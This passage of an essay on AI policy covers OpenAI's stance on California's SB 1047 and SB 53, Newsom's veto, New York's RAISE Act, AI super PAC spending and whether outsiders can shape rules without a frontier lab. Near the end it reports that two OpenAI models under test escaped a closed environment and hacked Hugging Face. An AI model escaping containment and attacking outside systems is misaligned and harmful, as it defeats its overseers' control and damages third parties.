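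Supporting strict federal licensing is consistent with opposing a state bill. Companies release frontier models to the whole country at once, and the government's weapons expertise is mostly federal. If several large states wrote different rules, developers might spend their effort reconciling them instead of working on safety. Some people with no lab's interests to protect held similar views. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), California Democrats in the House, wrote that they had defended their state's privacy and clean-air laws against federal preemption, but that California should defer to Congress on this subject. Unlike Kwon, they also said which parts of the bill they liked, including the whistleblower protections.

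However, a lab can prefer federal rules and still support a state bill while there are none. Anthropic (2025) also preferred federal rules but endorsed SB 53, arguing that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". OpenAI could have accepted SB 1047 as a stopgap for the same reason, or asked for an expiry date. Its position was consistent in August 2024, but Altman's rejection of prior approval in May 2025 makes it harder to believe that OpenAI opposed the California bill because it was waiting for stricter rules from Congress.

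Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that opposing SB 1047 was in some sense "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022". Under that plan, OpenAI and other companies would evaluate the long-term risks of AGI and make voluntary commitments about what to do when models crossed dangerous thresholds. Lawmakers could then use the results as a template for legislation.

This account explains much more clearly than the Charter how work inside a frontier lab could lead to better law. If Kokotajlo is right, OpenAI helped with the early steps and then resisted the last one. He is only one former employee, though, and he may have taken the plan more seriously than OpenAI's executives did. The plan eventually worked in part, since Senator Scott Wiener's office describes SB 53 as putting the companies' voluntary commitments into law.

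### Anthropic's different answer

Anthropic did not support SB 1047 at first either. In July 2024 it sent the legislature a list of amendments (Anthropic, 2024). It wanted to drop a proposed regulator called the Frontier Model Division, and to let the state sue before harm occurred only in narrow cases, such as when a company lied about its safety protocol. It argued that AI safety was too young a field for fixed rules, and that officials might be wrong about what works. Under its proposal, companies would write their own protocols, and a poor protocol would make them more likely to be liable if a catastrophe happened.

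Wiener accepted many of these changes. On 21 August, the date of Kwon's letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It thought companies like itself could manage the burden. It also agreed that the federal government might in theory handle national security risks best, but doubted that Congress would act in time. Anthropic did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

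Saunders and Kokotajlo cited this as the way a lab should behave, although they disagreed with some of the amendments. They had reason to disagree, because Anthropic clearly had influence over the bill and used much of it to make the bill less strict. It had also asked, unsuccessfully, for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report safety incidents, and for narrower whistleblower protections. Unlike OpenAI, though, it told lawmakers what it would accept and changed its position when they compromised.

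### The veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September, mainly because it singled out models by their cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

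Newsom's point about cost is fair. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but the $100 million minimum would have changed only with inflation. The bill would therefore not have covered a dangerous, newly trained model that cost less than that. But this is an argument for covering more models, and many of the bill's opponents wanted less regulation. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which is also about frontier models (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025), so size was probably not his only objection to SB 1047.

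Newsom did not accept OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that he disagreed with anyone who thought California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He did share Kwon's worry about innovation, but so did most of the bill's other opponents.

SB 1047 had many opponents, and several acted before OpenAI did. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener against the bill on 2 August. Eight California Democrats in the House, including Lofgren, wrote to Newsom on 15 August, and former Speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill. Kwon cited both Lofgren and Pelosi in his letter, so the frontier lab was relying on politicians' authority. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a veto the day after Kwon wrote, and a coalition of technology and business groups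 did so on 28 August, according to the Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). Roll Call (2024) also lists Google and Firefox maker Mozilla among the opponents.

The bill's opponents had different concerns. Lofgren and Eshoo thought the science of testing was too immature to support such a law, and feared that it would entrench the big AI companies. The Chamber of Commerce was especially worried about small businesses that relied on open-source models. OpenAI had less reason to worry about those businesses or about big AI companies becoming entrenched.

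Newsom named no company in his veto message. But he boasted in it that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he presumably noticed when OpenAI, the best known of them, warned of people leaving. That warning may have made the veto easier, though he would have been under heavy pressure to veto the bill even if Kwon had never written.

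## Can people without a leading AI lab shape AI policy?

Three nonprofits, none of which trained frontier models, sponsored California's SB 1047. The bill passed both houses of the legislature over the objections of OpenAI, Google and Meta, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Charter's argument depends on people without a frontier lab having less influence over policy than people with one. California is a good place to check this because people without a lab kept trying to influence policy there after the veto.

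### The sponsors of SB 1047

In California, a bill's sponsors are usually outside groups that help write it and campaign for it, while a legislator introduces it. Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, has a detailed account of this campaign. Alexander sided with the sponsors and relied on anonymous sources who supported the bill, so his account is more reliable on who did what than on why the sponsors lost.

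The Center for AI Safety, founded by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, probably supplied much of the technical knowledge. Encode Justice, a group started by teenagers and now called Encode, brought young activists and recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit, contributed CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster where academics could train their own models. Wiener had become interested in the subject at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists met to argue about the technology.

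The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. After opponents published a poll with loaded wording, people from both sides agreed on a fairer question, and Californians who were asked it supported the bill by 62% to 25%.

The campaign had some help from inside the industry. Hendrycks advised Musk's company xAI on safety, Musk endorsed the bill, and Anthropic came to view it favourably after winning amendments. But the Senate had passed an earlier version in May 2024, before Musk or Anthropic had expressed any support.

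Alexander suspects that Newsom listened to rich investors, especially Ron Conway, who had helped organise the technology industry against the 2021 attempt to remove Newsom from office. The evidence is circumstantial, but if Alexander is right, the sponsors lost to someone with money and old political friendships who did not run a frontier lab either.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on frontier models. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had opposed SB 1047. In July 2025 Wiener used the group's recommendations to expand SB 53 into a transparency measure for the largest AI companies, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The state Senate had already passed a smaller version 37 to 0 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection,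 2025). Encode sponsored SB 53 too, along with an affiliate of the Economic Security Project and a newer group, the Secure AI Project.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report on each new model when they release it. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The law also protects some whistleblowers. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

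SB 53 leaves out much of SB 1047. It has no compulsory outside audits and no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its penalties are far lower. Its 15-day reporting deadline is the one Anthropic failed to get in 2024. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that industry lobbying had weakened the bill, and found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had also narrowed the group of employees who could count as whistleblowers.

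New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had worked as a software engineer, wrote it with state senator Andrew Gounardes, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amendments kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but removed the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and most of the original penalties.

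Accounts differ on whether OpenAI supported SB 53. In September 2026 Lehane listed SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI had supported. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, calls SB 53 a law that OpenAI once opposed. Kwon said in October 2025 that the company had not opposed it and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards.

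The comments were in a letter to Newsom dated 11 August 2025, while the bill was pending. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) did not mention SB 53 by name or ask Newsom to veto anything. It proposed that California treat a developer as compliant with its rules if the developer had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. By Lehane's account, OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code and had already committed to working with CAISI. Under this proposal, OpenAI would therefore have met California's requirements almost from the first day. Lehane had a serious reason for the proposal, since federal agencies, unlike a state, can run tests that need classified information. But "supported" overstates what OpenAI was doing in August 2025.

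There is a good deal of truth both in the view that the labs followed the outsiders and in the view that the outsiders got only what the labs would accept. Legislators and nonprofits put mandatory frontier safety rules on the agenda and kept them there after a defeat, and OpenAI came to support laws it had not asked for. By September 2026 it was endorsing four more California bills, all of which the legislature had already passed. Lehane called letting the states build a baseline that Congress could later adopt "reverse federalism".

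But the labs and their allies had a lot of influence over the content. The rules that survived were mostly close to what the leading companies already did voluntarily, and those that could have stopped a release were removed. The two governors had their own reasons for wanting milder laws, so the labs were not responsible for every deletion. Still, if outsiders can get a law passed only after removing the parts labs most dislike, they have less influence than the law's title suggests.

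### Two people who left

Saunders and Kokotajlo, who wrote the open letter about SB 1047, tried to influence policy after leaving OpenAI. On 17 September 2024, Saunders testified to the Senate subcommittee that had heard Altman the year before. He asked for third-party testing before and after a model's release, an independent oversight body, and legal protection and a clear point of contact for employees who wanted to report problems.

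In *Written Testimony* (2024), Saunders also told the senators that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get around its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. An outside policy expert could have warned that labs might have poor security, but could not have given that first-hand account.

Kokotajlo's best-known work since leaving is *AI 2027*, a forecast he published in April 2025 with Alexander and three others. It describes, month by month, how AI companies might automate their own research and reach superintelligence within a few years. In one of its two endings, humans go extinct. Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it.

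Policymakers can read a paper without following its advice. In that interview, Vance worried that if America paused, China might not, and the administration went on to campaign against state AI laws. Saunders had no clear success in Congress either, although SB 53 later included a narrow version of the whistleblower protection he wanted. That is a modest record, but Altman, whose company had the most famous AI product in the world, did not get the licensing agency he wanted from the same subcommittee.

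However, both men were heard partly because they had worked at OpenAI. Saunders's hearing was titled "Insiders' Perspectives". Kokotajlo had a record as a forecaster before he joined OpenAI, but reporters nearly always introduced him as a former employee, and his willingness to give up his equity so that he could criticise the company made him more believable.

This helps the Charter's argument a little, because work at a frontier lab gives people knowledge and credibility that are hard to get elsewhere. But the two men kept both after they left, and used them to ask for rules that OpenAI opposed or had not offered. A person who wants this kind of influence may need to have worked at a lab, which is a much weaker requirement than running one. That requirement also can't justify founding a new lab when people can work at existing ones.

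### Influence that money can buy

Some of the industry's influence has little to do with being good at AI. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), studied how companies try to shape American AI policy. In January and February 2024, they did 17 interviews with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most at the time. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

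| Channel | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: deciding which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academia, such as research funding | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selecting what outsiders learn | 9 |
| Status, both technical and social | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
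| Donations and gifts | 4 |

The counts measure how often experts mentioned a channel, not how well it works, and 17 interviews is a small sample. They are still useful for judging the Charter's argument. Information management depends heavily on having a lab, because a company can't withhold facts about models it doesn't have. Status partly depends on having one too. One interviewee described executives who dismissed outside experts as out of date and claimed only "the builders" really understood AI, which is close to the cruder version of the Charter's argument. But any rich company can pay for lobbyists and professorships, whether or not it has a lab.

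Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors. Wei and colleagues also count industry influence as capture only if it leads to a policy against the public interest, so a lab persuading Congress to pass a good safety law would not count.

Few interviewees mentioned donations, but the interviews took place a year and a half before the industry began spending heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. It supports light regulation and federal preemption of state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election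 bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them. NOTUS reported that Conway was another main donor.

The Brockmans were due to give another $25 million in 2026 but did not. Brockman told OpenAI's staff in June that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the group had become, as Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. Brockman had said he made the first donation in a personal capacity, and OpenAI said no outside political group represented its views. Some OpenAI employees saw that donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, and a group of them pledged more than $200,000 to a rival super PAC.

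Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported early wins for Leading the Future's candidates in Texas and North Carolina in March. The group's biggest fight was against Bores, the RAISE Act's author, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. It spent about $8 million to defeat him in the Democratic primary in June. Fortune (2026) counted $19 million in spending to support him by groups that favoured stronger AI rules, including one backed by Anthropic.

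Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher told the AI companies that he would not "be taking my cues from either of you". The result is hard to call a victory for Leading the Future or for Anthropic.

The general election in November went worse. Leading the Future's largest spending in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. The side backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs lost nine of twelve close races called by the next morning, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Much of that money came from the cryptocurrency industry, so the figure is weaker evidence about AI donors than it seems. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

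The spending may have effects that election results don't show. A state legislator who watched Bores face $8 million of hostile advertising might decide not to write an AI bill, and there would be no record of that decision. At least one legislator, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, was not deterred. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he won his state Senate contest in June after attacking AI money in politics, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

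OpenAI also used the courts, sending subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, a sheriff's deputy delivered one to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. OpenAI's lawyers wanted to know about Encode's funding and any links to Musk, but they also asked for its communications about SB 53.

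Kwon explained that OpenAI was defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, and that it was reasonable to ask who was paying for it. That accounts for the questions about funding, but the request about SB 53 is harder to explain, because the bill had no obvious connection to whether OpenAI could change its corporate structure. Calvin saw the subpoena as intimidation, and Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that it did not seem great. Encode carried on, and SB 53 passed the following month. But answering a subpoena takes a much larger share of a small nonprofit's time than of OpenAI's, and OpenAI would have had this advantage even if it had made its money from something other than AI.

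### What the labs see first

The best defence of the Charter's argument is that frontier labs learn about new dangers before anyone else, so rules written without them may miss important ones. In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this, as Constantin notes, but OpenAI disclosed it anyway. In August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. No other major lab had yet asked for changes to the law.

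Labs also know which rules they can carry out. A legislator can order a company to test for a dangerous ability when no reliable test exists, and the company will probably file paperwork that doesn't show whether its system has that ability. And laws are much easier to enforce when companies cooperate, especially if they understand their systems far better than the inspectors do.

However, the Hugging Face incident supports this defence less than it first appears to. Two years before OpenAI asked California to cover models in training, SB 1047 already included duties that began before training, so lawmakers did not need to see the incident first. Wiener now says that Newsom was wrong to veto SB 1047 and sign a narrower law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). It is also circular to say that labs must advise on the rules because only they have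 the facts, if the facts are private because no rule makes labs share them. The letter that Saunders attached to his testimony made this point in 2024, noting that AI companies had only weak obligations to tell governments about risks and none to tell the public.

The UK AI Security Institute is the strongest example of how to get the facts about frontier models without building them. The British government set it up in November 2023 to test these models. It has examined models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release, and it can tell ministers what a model can do, so they don't have to rely on the company's word.

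The UK's AI Security Institute still depends on the leading labs for access to their models and for some of its senior staff. Companies have given it access voluntarily, and in April 2024 Politico reported that several leading labs had yet to let it test models before release. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, both previously worked at OpenAI. A government can hire people like them without building a frontier model, but access is harder to secure because a lab that gives it voluntarily can decide how much to give and when. Parliament could change that by making access compulsory.
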